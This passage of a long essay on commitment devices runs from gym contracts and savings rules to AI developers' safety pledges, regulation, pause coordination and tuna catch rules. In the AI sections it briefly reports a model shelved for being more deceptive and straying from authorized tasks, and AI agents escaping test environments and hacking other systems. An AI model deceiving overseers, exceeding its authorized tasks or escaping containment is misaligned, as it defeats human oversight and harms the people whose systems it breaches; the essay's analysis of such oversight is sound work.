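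Carrera and colleagues also offered members $80 on condition that they went *fewer* than 12 times. Between 27% and 34% accepted such an offer, depending on the number of visits in the contract. About half of the people who took a contract to go more also took one to go less. Hardly anyone can need help with both, so some people must have misjudged the offers or simply been inclined to say yes. When the researchers told members that people at this gym tend to overestimate how often they will go, demand for the contracts to go more fell.

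The average person who signed a contract to go to the gym more lost an estimated $8 to $19, depending on the contract. Many missed the target and lost the $80, and others put off their visits and crammed them in at the end. Society came out slightly ahead, because the forfeited money could benefit someone else, but a plain subsidy for each visit would have increased exercise by the same amount at a lower cost to everyone. These estimates depend on a model of one gym, so they don't show that commitment contracts fail in general. But they do show that a contract can be in high demand and change behaviour a lot without helping the people who sign it.

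### Promises made before the facts are known

Even someone who knows their own weaknesses can't foresee everything that will happen after they make a promise, so a promise strict enough to prevent a bad decision may also prevent the right one.

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, worked out the best compromise between the two for a saver with present bias. The saver divides a sum between now and later, but learns how badly they need money now, measured by a number $\theta$, only after committing themselves. Commitment and flexibility conflict because only the saver can observe $\theta$, and a saver who is merely tempted will claim to be in need. If an outsider could verify $\theta$, the contract could state the right amount for each value, and the conflict would disappear.

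When the time comes, a saver with need $\theta$ spends as much as an unbiased person with need $\theta/\beta$. If $\beta$ is 0.8 and real needs never exceed 1.5, anyone whose need is above 1.2 will want to spend more than any real need could justify. There is no reason to leave such people a choice. The best rule restricts some people below that point as well. It sets a minimum level of saving, at the amount that a saver with need $\theta_p$ would freely choose, where

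$$\frac{\theta_p}{\beta} = E[\theta \mid \theta \ge \theta_p]$$

At this threshold, the need suggested by the saver's spending equals the average real need of everyone the minimum restricts. Everyone else chooses freely. If needs are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, the threshold is 1. For a saver with 100 to divide and logarithmic utility (each 1% increase in spending adds the same satisfaction), the minimum is 44.

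| Need for money now | Ideal saving | Saving without a rule | Saving with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67 | 62 | 62 |
| 1.0 | 50 | 44 | 44 |
| 1.25 | 44 | 39 | 44 |
| 1.5 | 40 | 35 | 44 |

The person in greatest need has to save 4 more than they should. Fixing everyone's saving at 50 would be further from the ideal at both ends of the table. But if $\beta$ were only 0.5, the threshold would drop to the lowest possible need, and everyone would have to save 50 whatever their need.

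A simple minimum is the best rule only if high needs don't become rare too abruptly. With $f(\theta)$ as the density of needs, the condition is that everywhere below the threshold

$$\frac{\theta f'(\theta)}{f(\theta)} \ge -\frac{2-\beta}{1-\beta}$$

For $\beta = 0.8$ the right-hand side is −6, so the density may fall by at most about 6% for each 1% increase in need. Where it falls faster, removing a range of options from the middle helps. Savers who would have chosen an option in that range have to move to one of its edges, and most of them are closer to the edge with more saving.

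In their comment on *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Ambrus and Egorov corrected two of the paper's more general results. They showed that the best arrangement can include "money burning", in which the saver gives up money that nobody receives. Even the people in greatest need can lose money this way. The waste can be worthwhile because it makes a false claim of need expensive.

The same trade-off arises when voters want to limit a government that likes spending more than they do. Amador and colleagues show that a cap on spending can then serve the same purpose as the minimum. Halac and Yared, who study fiscal rules for governments with present bias, point out that a constitution can't prescribe a policy for every possible shock.

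Both models assume that whoever writes the rule knows how strong the bias is and how needs are distributed. The gym members didn't know their own bias, and some events don't fit any distribution the rule's designer had in mind. The nicotine strips in the smoking study should have turned a shade between white and red, but a few turned blue, probably because of a tuberculosis drug. The contract didn't cover blue strips, and the bank returned the deposit of the one client affected.

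### Proving a need, or paying to leave

A promise that can't cover every case can include a way out. The locked savings accounts released money early to clients who brought a hospital bill, a death certificate for a family member or official proof that they had moved away. Nobody used these exits in the first six months, so they didn't undermine the lock. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) describes a similar arrangement in world trade. Governments may set any tariff below an agreed cap, but they have to show that circumstances justify exceeding it. Some fishing rules have exception clauses too.

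Proof works well when outsiders can check it easily. When they can't, a penalty for overriding the commitment can separate the serious cases from the rest. In 1992 Susanne Lohmann analysed the case of a government that appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. Such a banker keeps inflation low but does too little in a severe crisis. If the government can dismiss the banker only at some harm to itself, the banker will give way in an extreme shock to avoid dismissal and can ignore the government's wishes the rest of the time.

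The earlier inflation example shows how large the penalty for breaking a promise should be. If a crisis comes in one year out of ten and makes unemployment five times as important, the government minimizes $x^2 + 40u$ in that year. Breaking a promise of zero inflation still gains the government 4 in an ordinary year, but it gains 100 in a crisis. People form their expectations before they know which kind of year it will be.

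| Arrangement | Inflation in an ordinary year | Inflation in a crisis | Average loss, compared with an unbreakable promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | 2% | 10% | 2.1 higher |
| Unbreakable promise of zero | 0% | 0% | – |
| Promise that costs 6 to break | 0% | 10% | 3.8 lower |

The government does best with a promise that it breaks in one year out of ten. A penalty of 2 for breaking the promise would be too low, because the government would break it every year. With a penalty above 100, it would never break it. With any penalty between 4 and 100, it would break the promise only in crises, and penalties near the lower end of this range waste least. But a government that underestimates its own temptation, as John's clients did, will set the penalty too low, so it is sensible to aim somewhat above the minimum.

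### What a working commitment needs

A penalty only deters someone who expects to pay it. Let $P$ be the penalty, $q$ the chance that a breach comes to light and $e$ the chance that whoever holds the penalty then imposes it. If breaking the promise gains $T$ when the promise should hold, and $B$ when breaking it is right, the commitment works as intended when

$$T < q\,e\,P < B$$

If someone gains 4 by breaking a promise, a penalty of 6 is enough to deter them, provided detection and enforcement are certain. If half of all breaches go unnoticed, the expected penalty is only 3, which is too little to deter a breach. When the promise is meant to make a rival give way, the rival must also believe the penalty is real.

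$q$ stays high only if the promise concerns something that others can check at a time the promiser can't choose. Smokers knew the date of the six-month test up to four weeks ahead and could pass it by abstaining for a few days. This is one reason Giné and colleagues relied on the surprise test at twelve months, when nobody had money at stake. Clients with locked savings accounts and an amount-based goal could also have got around the lock by borrowing the missing sum for five minutes and withdrawing everything, although Ashraf and colleagues saw no sign that anyone did.

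For $e$ to be high, someone else has to control the penalty. Most savers in that study also bought a locked coin box. Only the bank had the key, but the savers could easily have broken the box open. If a government can cancel its own fine, the fine is just a second promise, no firmer than the first. AI companies that can rewrite their own safety policies are in a similar position. The outsider also needs the right incentives. A bank that kept the forfeited deposits would profit when its clients failed, so in both studies with forfeits the money went to charity.

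Finally, the third party in the buyer's bet must be someone who would refuse to cancel it, or whom the buyer can't reach in time. Otherwise, once the seller refuses $12,000, the buyer can offer the third party $1,000 to cancel the bet, buy the house for $15,000 and still come out $4,000 ahead. The third party has reason to accept, because he receives nothing if there is no sale. A seller who expects this won't accept $12,000.

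## What binds AI developers and governments

AI developers' most detailed promises about dangerous models are if-then commitments. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if they aren't ready. Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea a year earlier, hoped that companies would try out such promises and that regulators could later enforce the ones that worked.

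### Promises tied to events

Karnofsky's main example of a tripwire is an AI model's ability to talk a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. A developer whose model has this ability may offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice, and must keep the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. A developer that can't do both shouldn't deploy the model or even store it.

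People who disagree about when a model will have the tripwire ability can accept the same promise, because it sets no date. Suppose testing for the ability costs 1 a year until a model has it, and the safeguards cost 10 a year from then on. Over ten years, someone who expects a model to have the ability after one year expects to pay 91, while a sceptic who doesn't expect it within the decade expects to pay 10. Requiring the safeguards from today would cost 100 in either case, and the sceptic would oppose it.

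Like a thermostat, an if-then commitment relies on a measurement instead of a forecast, so the measurement must be good. The ideal test would give novices an AI model and see whether they could build a real weapon, but it would be too dangerous to run. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, describes substitutes. The least demanding compares a new model's general scores with those of a model already judged safe. A more demanding test checks whether the model supplies something novices lack, such as laboratory skills. In the most realistic test, novices carry out a harmless simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without.

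A model that fails an easy test probably lacks the dangerous ability, but passing one proves little, since the model may have memorized similar questions. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, so that the safeguards take effect when tests show the model is near the tripwire. A wider buffer gives more time to respond but produces more false alarms.

### One threshold, from sign to safeguard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect in July, includes a threshold for automated research. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers for at most five times what those employees cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate, provided automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling and the trend seems likely to lead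 to further acceleration.

Twice the rate means two years' progress in one. If a normal year multiplies effective computing power (more chips and better algorithms combined) by 9, a year at twice the rate multiplies it by 9 × 9, or 81. Anthropic has to compare the current pace both with the fastest it has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, and with the pace it would expect today without that help, which nobody can observe.

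In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which had access to the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the mid-July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged from METR's public assessment that Anthropic had crossed it by November. Cotra works at METR but had no part in that assessment. The plausible range for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3, so the data could hardly establish whether it was above or below 2.

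On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the declaration in an amended prospectus for the company's share offering but found no separate announcement. Anthropic based the declaration on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had said its newest model, Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold by itself.

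Counting expected progress gives Anthropic time to respond. The company admitted in the same filings that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened. But expected progress is a forecast, and if-then commitments were appealing because they didn't need one. Outsiders can't check this forecast, because Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing the company's projections for future models.

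The policy has two lists of what should happen at the threshold.

| Danger | What Anthropic plans to do itself | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of a model | Ambitious research projects on security | A strong argument that even teams backed by leading states would gain little ability to cause a catastrophe |
| Insiders | Log all critical development work and have AI search the logs | Controls that hold even against the chief executive |
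| Misaligned AI | Systematic assessments of its models | A strong argument that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves |

Most of Anthropic's own plans are for activities, while the recommendations describe results. The company could finish every planned project and still be unable to argue convincingly that its models are safe. It says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally.

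So far, crossing the threshold has led to more study. Anthropic said in November that it was still evaluating the implications. On 2 December it still listed the July version of the policy as current (Anthropic, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is preparing proposals on the speed of research because policies against deploying dangerous models may not be enough.

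### What became of the pledge to pause

The original policy went further. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since.

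| Version | Pledge to pause | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause if safeguards aren't ready | – |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Kept | Full tests every six months instead of three; a threshold for AI that can copy itself and adapt becomes a "checkpoint" |
| 2.1 and 2.2, March and May 2025 | Kept | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance; security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
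| 3.0, February 2026 | Kept only for some situations involving rivals | Public safety roadmaps and risk reports |
| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | As in 3.0, with a reminder that Anthropic may always choose to pause | Threshold for automated research redefined twice |

While the pledge was in force, it changed what Anthropic did. Karnofsky quotes the company as saying that several teams had to hire heavily to have a reasonable chance of being ready for the next safety level. In May 2025 Anthropic applied that level's protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold. Eight days earlier, it had removed the insiders from the threats that the security standard covered.

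Anthropic (2026) also keeps a review of its first year under the policy on its website. The company had finished one round of tests three days late, left out some basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, and in one domain hadn't designed its tests to establish the promised buffer. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then doubled the interval between tests and dropped the fixed buffer. Both changes may have been sensible, but a company is under little pressure to meet its own rules if it can relax them after failing to meet them.

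*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a detailed scoring scheme to compare what 16 companies had disclosed with the eight promises that companies had made to the US government from 2023. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, but the average was little more than 50%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The method can't distinguish a company that does nothing from one that keeps its precautions secret, so low scores show that outsiders could verify little but don't prove that companies broke their promises.

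When Anthropic dropped the general pledge to pause, it said that the danger depends on every developer. If one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited increased competition and a lack of effective regulation.

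Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers considered the commitment broken, and that some concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. He asks why anyone else should make such a promise if Anthropic couldn't keep one.

Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused and its rivals didn't, had not yet arisen, which means it withdrew the pledge before having to keep it. Two weeks earlier, it had said that it was increasingly difficult to confidently rule out reaching its threshold for AI research. Giving notice is better than breaking a promise in secret, since rivals and legislators can adjust their plans. But a commitment device has to hold when it becomes hard to keep, and Anthropic abandoned this one when that only looked likely. Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, so it could have foreseen that competition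 would give it a reason to change course.

The other leading developers had escape clauses. According to Karnofsky, OpenAI's framework in 2024 allowed it to develop a model further only if the risk remaining after safeguards was no worse than "high". The April 2025 revision let OpenAI lower its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm the release, announce the change and judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it would have to stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones.

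Anthropic's remaining commitments depend on its competitors. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at the frontier can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their precautions, delaying its models until it can do so. It will also delay its models if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead. Anthropic decides whether the evidence is good enough in both cases.

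*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* would allow even less flexibility, arguing that developers should honour the promises they would have made a few years ago. A promise written in 2020 might have required a pause once AI showed deceptive behavior, which it has since done. The argument helps guard against getting used to warning signs, but early thresholds can be wrong. Anthropic demoted its threshold for self-copying AI because it decided that this ability, at the level first specified, didn't need the stronger protections. When a threshold moves, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company has learned something or merely given in to temptation.

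### Restraint decided at the time

Developers have also held back models without a specific public promise to do so. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks.

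At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). It also delayed a training run, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Its policy did not require a pause at the threshold it had just crossed.

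These decisions show that safety staff can stop a product shortly before its launch. They are weaker evidence that a standard would hold when the company had much to lose, because the delay was short: OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. Suppose a company bound by its standards would shelve a failing model 90% of the time, and a company that weighs each case would do so 60% of the time when the delay is short. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should now put the chance that OpenAI is bound at 60%. If shelving the model had meant losing a year, and the unbound company would have done it only 10% of the time, the same decision would have raised the chance to 90%.

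A company that waits to decide until a problem arises can respond even if no threshold covered it. But its rivals can't count on what it will decide. A company considering a pause needs to know what its competitors will do, and their past good decisions are only a rough guide.

### Checks and penalties from outside

Amodei proposes that outside specialists work inside each company as evaluators, with access like an employee's. They would check that the company keeps its commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training processes and its finished models, which would make a breach harder to hide. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Anthropic committed to the arrangement in September and has since begun working with evaluators. In his second essay, Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps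 across the industry.

METR could calculate the factor of 1.97 and conclude that the public report understated the acceleration only because it had access to Anthropic's private figures. Yet it had to accept Anthropic's redactions. A bank supervisor answers to an authority that can restrict the bank's business, whereas an evaluator invited by a company can do no more than publish criticism, and the company can withdraw the invitation.

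Laws add penalties to what companies had promised voluntarily. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, so the voluntary promises partly achieved what Karnofsky wanted from them. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

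SB 53 legally requires a developer to keep the promises in its framework for as long as they remain there, but the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic uses separate documents where legal requirements differ from its own policy, so California may not be able to enforce everything the company has promised the public.

| Arrangement | Who checks | Who punishes | Way out |
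|---|---|---|---|
| Company framework | The company, with some outside review | Staff, customers and public opinion | A vote of the board |
| Embedded evaluators | METR or a similar group | Nobody directly | The company ends their access |
| SB 53 | California, largely from companies' own reports | The state's attorney general, with up to $1 million per violation | Revise the framework |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | The Commission, with fines or limits on market access | Leave the EU market |

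The EU's sanctions are much heavier. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). A Chinese article by 龙, *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发*, put Anthropic on course for an annualized revenue of $50 billion by the end of June. At that rate, California's maximum fine for one violation is about ten minutes' revenue, and the EU's is $1.5 billion, or eleven days' revenue. With a 50% chance of punishment, the EU's fine would deter only breaches worth less than $750 million. Exclusion from the market could be a stronger threat, since it would cost the company $10 billion a year if a fifth of its revenue came from the EU.

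The Commission has yet to show that it will use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the law constrains developers least before release, which is when OpenAI's agents did their damage at Hugging Face.

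Members of the US Congress have put forward three major proposals, none of which is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies, make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its provisions would take 18 months to start. At its recent rate, METR's measure would grow 32-fold in that time.

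Liability lets a court set damages to match the harm, without a fixed ceiling. But it works badly for the largest harms. If a company worth $1 trillion causes $10 trillion of damage, its owners can lose at most a tenth of what it owes, and after a sufficiently bad catastrophe there may be no court to award anything. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls liability vital but insufficient on its own. Amodei, whose essay he is discussing, also wants both regulation and liability.

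Governments can abandon their commitments too. A president can revoke an executive order without Congress, as happened to the 2023 order on AI, but repealing a federal law normally requires the approval of both houses and the president's signature. Congress could also override California's law with a weaker federal one. A draft bill by Anthropic that leaked in the autumn would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubted it was better than no bill at all. Amodei has since said that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

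### When each pauses only if the other does

Suppose two companies each choose whether to pause or race. The numbers show how good each outcome is for company A and then for company B, counting both profit and the risk of catastrophe.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each company prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. If A thinks B will pause with probability $p$, pausing is worth $4p$ to A and racing is worth $3p + 2(1-p)$, so A should pause only if $p$ is greater than $2/3$. Both companies would be better off if both paused, but they may race only because neither trusts the other enough.

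Trust becomes harder as the number of companies grows. If a company has five rivals, each 90% likely to pause independently of the others, the chance that all five pause is only 59%. If the company needs all of them to pause, 90% confidence in each is too little.

Verification reduces how much A must trust B in order to pause. If A can see immediately that B is racing, A can resume racing and get 2 instead of 0. Pausing is then better for A if there is any chance that B will pause too. If A notices late and gets 1, pausing is better only if A is more than 50% confident that B will pause.

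Now suppose the winner's prize is larger, so that racing while the other pauses is worth 7. Racing is then better whatever the other company does, and trust can't solve the problem. Verification still can, if the companies agree that each will resume when it catches the other cheating. If cheating comes to light in time with probability $q$, a cheater can expect

$$7(1-q) + 2q = 7 - 5q$$

Honouring the agreement is worth 4, so cheating is the worse choice when $q$ exceeds 60%. False alarms raise that threshold. If false alarms end one in five honest pauses, honouring the agreement is worth only 3.6 on average, and $q$ has to exceed 68%.

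Embedded evaluators could supply much of this verification, but only in the companies that admit them. Evaluators at Anthropic let OpenAI see whether Anthropic has paused, but they don't show Anthropic what OpenAI is doing. Anthropic needs evidence about its rivals to carry out its commitments to match careful ones. If every company promises to pause once it sees the others pause, they can all keep racing without breaking their promises, so someone has to set a common starting date. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult for companies and will need government support.

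Amodei also hopes to change the incentives through a "race to the top", in which good safety practices attract staff and customers until competitors copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. This could work for practices that cost little, and it might reduce the reward for racing. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, and so encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well.

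### The United States and China

Two governments face a similar choice, but no court above them can punish a breach. The government that gains less from an agreement needs closer monitoring. Suppose a joint pause is worth 4 to the United States but only 3 to China, because it would preserve the American lead. As before, open racing is worth 2 to each and successful cheating 7. The United States would then keep the agreement if its own cheating would be detected more than 60% of the time, while China would keep it only if that figure were above 80%.

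Amodei wants the United States to seek an agreement with China while keeping its export controls on advanced chips. The controls could help or hinder an agreement. If they cut the value to China of racing openly from 2 to 1, while the pause is still worth 3 and the prize for successful cheating is unchanged, the detection rate needed to deter cheating falls from 80% to 67%. But if the controls continue during the pause and lower its value to China to 2, the rate needed rises to 83%. An offer to relax some controls while China complies might therefore do more for an agreement than the controls do.

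Secret training runs will be difficult to detect reliably. In its June essay *When AI Builds Itself*, Anthropic warned that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and use equipment that also has ordinary uses. It added that a country that secretly continued while others paused might take the lead.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several proposals and suggests a treaty covering AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models, security and company governance, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. A computing threshold makes inspection easier because inspectors can look for large concentrations of chips more easily than for dangerous ideas. However, training compute now predicts capability less well than it did, so the treaty would have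 to lower its threshold or cover other methods as they improved.

Amodei reports that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it depends on what each government chooses to report and wouldn't reveal a hidden training run.

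## Rules agreed in advance and tested on simulated futures

In the 1990s the countries that fish for southern bluefin tuna struggled to agree on how much to catch. Their scientists disagreed about how many fish were left, how fast the stock could grow and how to find out. The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) says its decision-making broke down as a result. In 2002 it began to look for a rule that would work acceptably whichever scientists were right.

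In management strategy evaluation, the parties agree on a formula that turns measurements into a catch limit, after scientists have tested it on many rival models of the fish stock. ICCAT's *Specifications for MSE Trials for Atlantic Bluefin Tuna* (2021) reserves the name "management procedure" for a fully specified strategy that has passed such tests. The method combines the three strategies. The formula has to work across a whole set of models, as in robust control. It adjusts the catch limit as new measurements come in, and regular reviews can replace it, as in adaptive management. The parties also commit to the formula before they know what quotas it will give them.

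Kurota, Hiramatsu and colleagues (2010) recount in *Developing a management procedure robust to uncertainty for southern bluefin tuna* that the CCSBT adopted its first tested rule in 2005 but never used it, because evidence soon emerged that countries might have substantially underreported their past catches. According to New Zealand's *Southern Bluefin Tuna (STN)*, a review of Japanese fish markets found that traders had sold far more southern bluefin since the mid-1980s than official figures could explain, but it couldn't establish where the extra fish came from. The scientists had fitted their models to false data and had to start almost from the beginning.

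### How the tests work

In each simulation, one of the rival models serves as the operating model, which tracks an imaginary fish stock and generates measurements as noisy as those from real monitoring. The candidate rule sets a quota from those measurements alone. The boats then take their catch, the stock changes, and the cycle repeats for simulated decades. Afterwards, the scientists check how much the boats caught, how sharply the quotas changed and whether the stock collapsed.

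For the current rule, Hillary, Preece and Davies (2019), in *Updates to the SBT OM*, list 432 combinations of assumptions.

| What varies | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| Young fish produced by a stock at 20% of its original size, relative to the original number | 60%, 70% or 80% |
| Natural deaths per year among the youngest fish | 30%, 33%, 36% or 39% |
| Natural deaths per year among ten-year-olds | 5%, 8% or 11% |
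| How much more older fish contribute to reproduction | three versions |
| How to calculate the index of catch rates | two versions |
| Which ages of fish the catch rates reflect | two versions |

The scientists drew 2,000 samples from these combinations, favouring death rates that fitted past data well. They then tuned the rule until the stock reached 30% of its original level by 2035 in half of the simulated futures. The parties accepted an even chance of missing this target, but also required a 70% chance of reaching at least 20% by the same date. A worst-case engineering design would have had to succeed in all of the simulated futures.

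### From measurements to a quota

The current rule, called the Cape Town Procedure, has applied since 2021. It relies on three kinds of monitoring.

To count young fish, scientists take a tiny tissue sample from two-year-olds and release them. A year later they sample the catch of three-year-olds and look for matching DNA. If they released $T$ fish, sampled $S$ in the catch and found $R$ matches, the estimated number of two-year-olds is

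$$N = \frac{T\,S}{R}$$

In 2017 they released 6,480 fish, and the next year they found 67 of them in a sample of 11,932, which implies a population of 1.15 million two-year-olds. To estimate the number of adults, they use DNA to find parent-offspring and half-sibling pairs among the sampled fish, because such pairs are rarer when there are more adults. The third measure is the catch rate of Japanese longliners, boats that set long lines of baited hooks.

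The formula combines the three:

$$\text{new quota} = \text{old quota}\times(1+\Delta_{\text{catch rate}}+\Delta_{\text{adults}})\times M_{\text{young}}$$

$M_{\text{young}}$ is 1 as long as the average number of two-year-olds is between 1 million and 2.6 million. Outside that range, the rule deliberately responds more strongly to low averages than to high ones. An average 20% below the lower limit cuts the quota by 28%, while an average 20% above the upper limit raises it by only 5%.

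Hillary, Preece and Davies (2025), in *Running the Cape Town Procedure for 2025*, show what the formula gave for 2027 to 2029. The average for young fish was 1.83 million, so $M_{\text{young}}$ was 1. The adults were increasing slightly faster than required, which added 0.8%. The catch-rate index averaged 1.99 over four years, well above its upper limit of 1.42, and so

$$\Delta_{\text{catch rate}} = 0.9\left(\frac{1.99}{1.42}-1\right) = 0.36$$

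Together these would have raised the quota of 20,647 tonnes by 7,634 tonnes. But the rule never changes the quota by more than 3,000 tonnes at a time, so the new quota was 23,647 tonnes. This cap limits the damage from a false signal, but it also applies to cuts. In a real collapse, the formula alone could reduce a quota of this size by only 15%, and could not reduce it again for three years.

Almost all of the increase came from the catch rates. If they had been inside their neutral range, the quota would have risen by only 174 tonnes. This kind of measure misled Canada about its cod, and it has a similar weakness here. Japanese boats now fish in fewer places, so analysts must estimate catch rates for the areas without fishing. Preece, Davies and Hillary (2025), in *Evaluation of exceptional circumstances*, warn that these estimates were high from 2022 to 2024. They recommended a further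 review but kept the increase, because the stock was clearly growing.

### When the rule may be set aside

An escape clause covers situations for which nobody tested the rule. Under CCSBT's *Metarules for the Cape Town Procedure*, scientists check every year whether the measurements, the fish and the fishing are still within the range of the simulations. For a measurement, this is usually the range that contained 95% of the simulated values. If something falls outside, the scientists judge how serious it is and advise the member countries, who decide what to do. When the danger is overfishing, the formula's quota becomes an upper limit, and an urgent new assessment determines how far below it to set the actual quota. The metarules explicitly rule out using the clause for "tinkering" with quotas.

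Scientists have invoked it several times, but the CCSBT's account of past cases includes no recommendation to change the quota. In 2025 they invoked it because the commission had cut the money for counting young fish. *Impacts of changes to the gene-tagging program* (2025) points out that the reduced programme no longer matched the one in the simulations. The scientific committee kept the quota but strongly recommended restoring the programme, according to CCSBT's *Chairman's report of the Thirtieth Meeting of the Extended Scientific Committee* (2025). In 2026 the catch rate was so high that it fell outside the tested range. The committee again judged the risk low, and the members adopted the quota of 23,647 tonnes.

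The clause therefore hasn't become an excuse for ignoring the rule. But the stock grew throughout these years, so nobody knows whether the members would accept a deep cut.

### Twenty-eight per cent

The stock has recovered well. The CCSBT measures it by total reproductive output, which weights each fish by its contribution to reproduction. This was 10% of its original level in 2009, 20% in 2020 and 23% in 2023. In its 2026 assessment, the CCSBT estimates it at 28%, with a range of 21% to 37%. Fishing pressure is about 55% of the level that would give the largest long-term catch.

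The stock recovered sooner than forecast. The CCSBT originally aimed for a 70% chance of reaching 20% by 2035, and the stock got there around 2020. The CCSBT now expects to meet its 30% target by 2028 instead of 2035. The rule worked despite the inaccurate forecasts because it didn't depend on these dates and responded to the actual size of the stock.

Some of the recovery was luck. Hillary and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the fish born in 2013 were by far the most numerous generation in four decades. Without a second stock for comparison, we also can't tell what would have happened without the rule. Still, some people had predicted that the fishery would collapse even if all commercial fishing stopped. *A scientific alternative to moratoria for rebuilding depleted international tuna stocks* (Hillary, Preece and colleagues, 2016) presented the rule as an alternative to closure, and the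 stock has nearly tripled while commercial fishing continued.

The tuna stock's slow growth helped. The 2029 quota depends on data from 2024 or earlier, a delay of about five years. The stock doubled roughly every 11 years between 2009 and 2026, and at that rate it completes less than half a doubling in five years. At METR's November pace, AI's time horizon would double more than 16 times over the same period.

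Other fisheries are copying the approach. A decade ago, Pacific bluefin had fallen to 2.6% of its historic population. Its managers agreed on a similar rule in September 2026, after ten years of research and mediation (De Augustinis, 2026, *Pacific bluefin tuna will get some help as countries agree to*). The commission for the other side of the ocean has since adopted an identical rule, so both will manage the fish under the same rule from January (Ligaiula, 2026, *WCPFC23 adopts new management rules for Pacific bluefin tuna*). But at the September meeting, managers failed to agree on a rule for three other tuna species.

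### Searching for failures

In robust decision making, analysts start with a plan and look for the futures in which it fails. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND, an American research institute, set out the approach in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts run the plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, without first deciding how likely each one is. A search algorithm then looks for a simple description of the failures.

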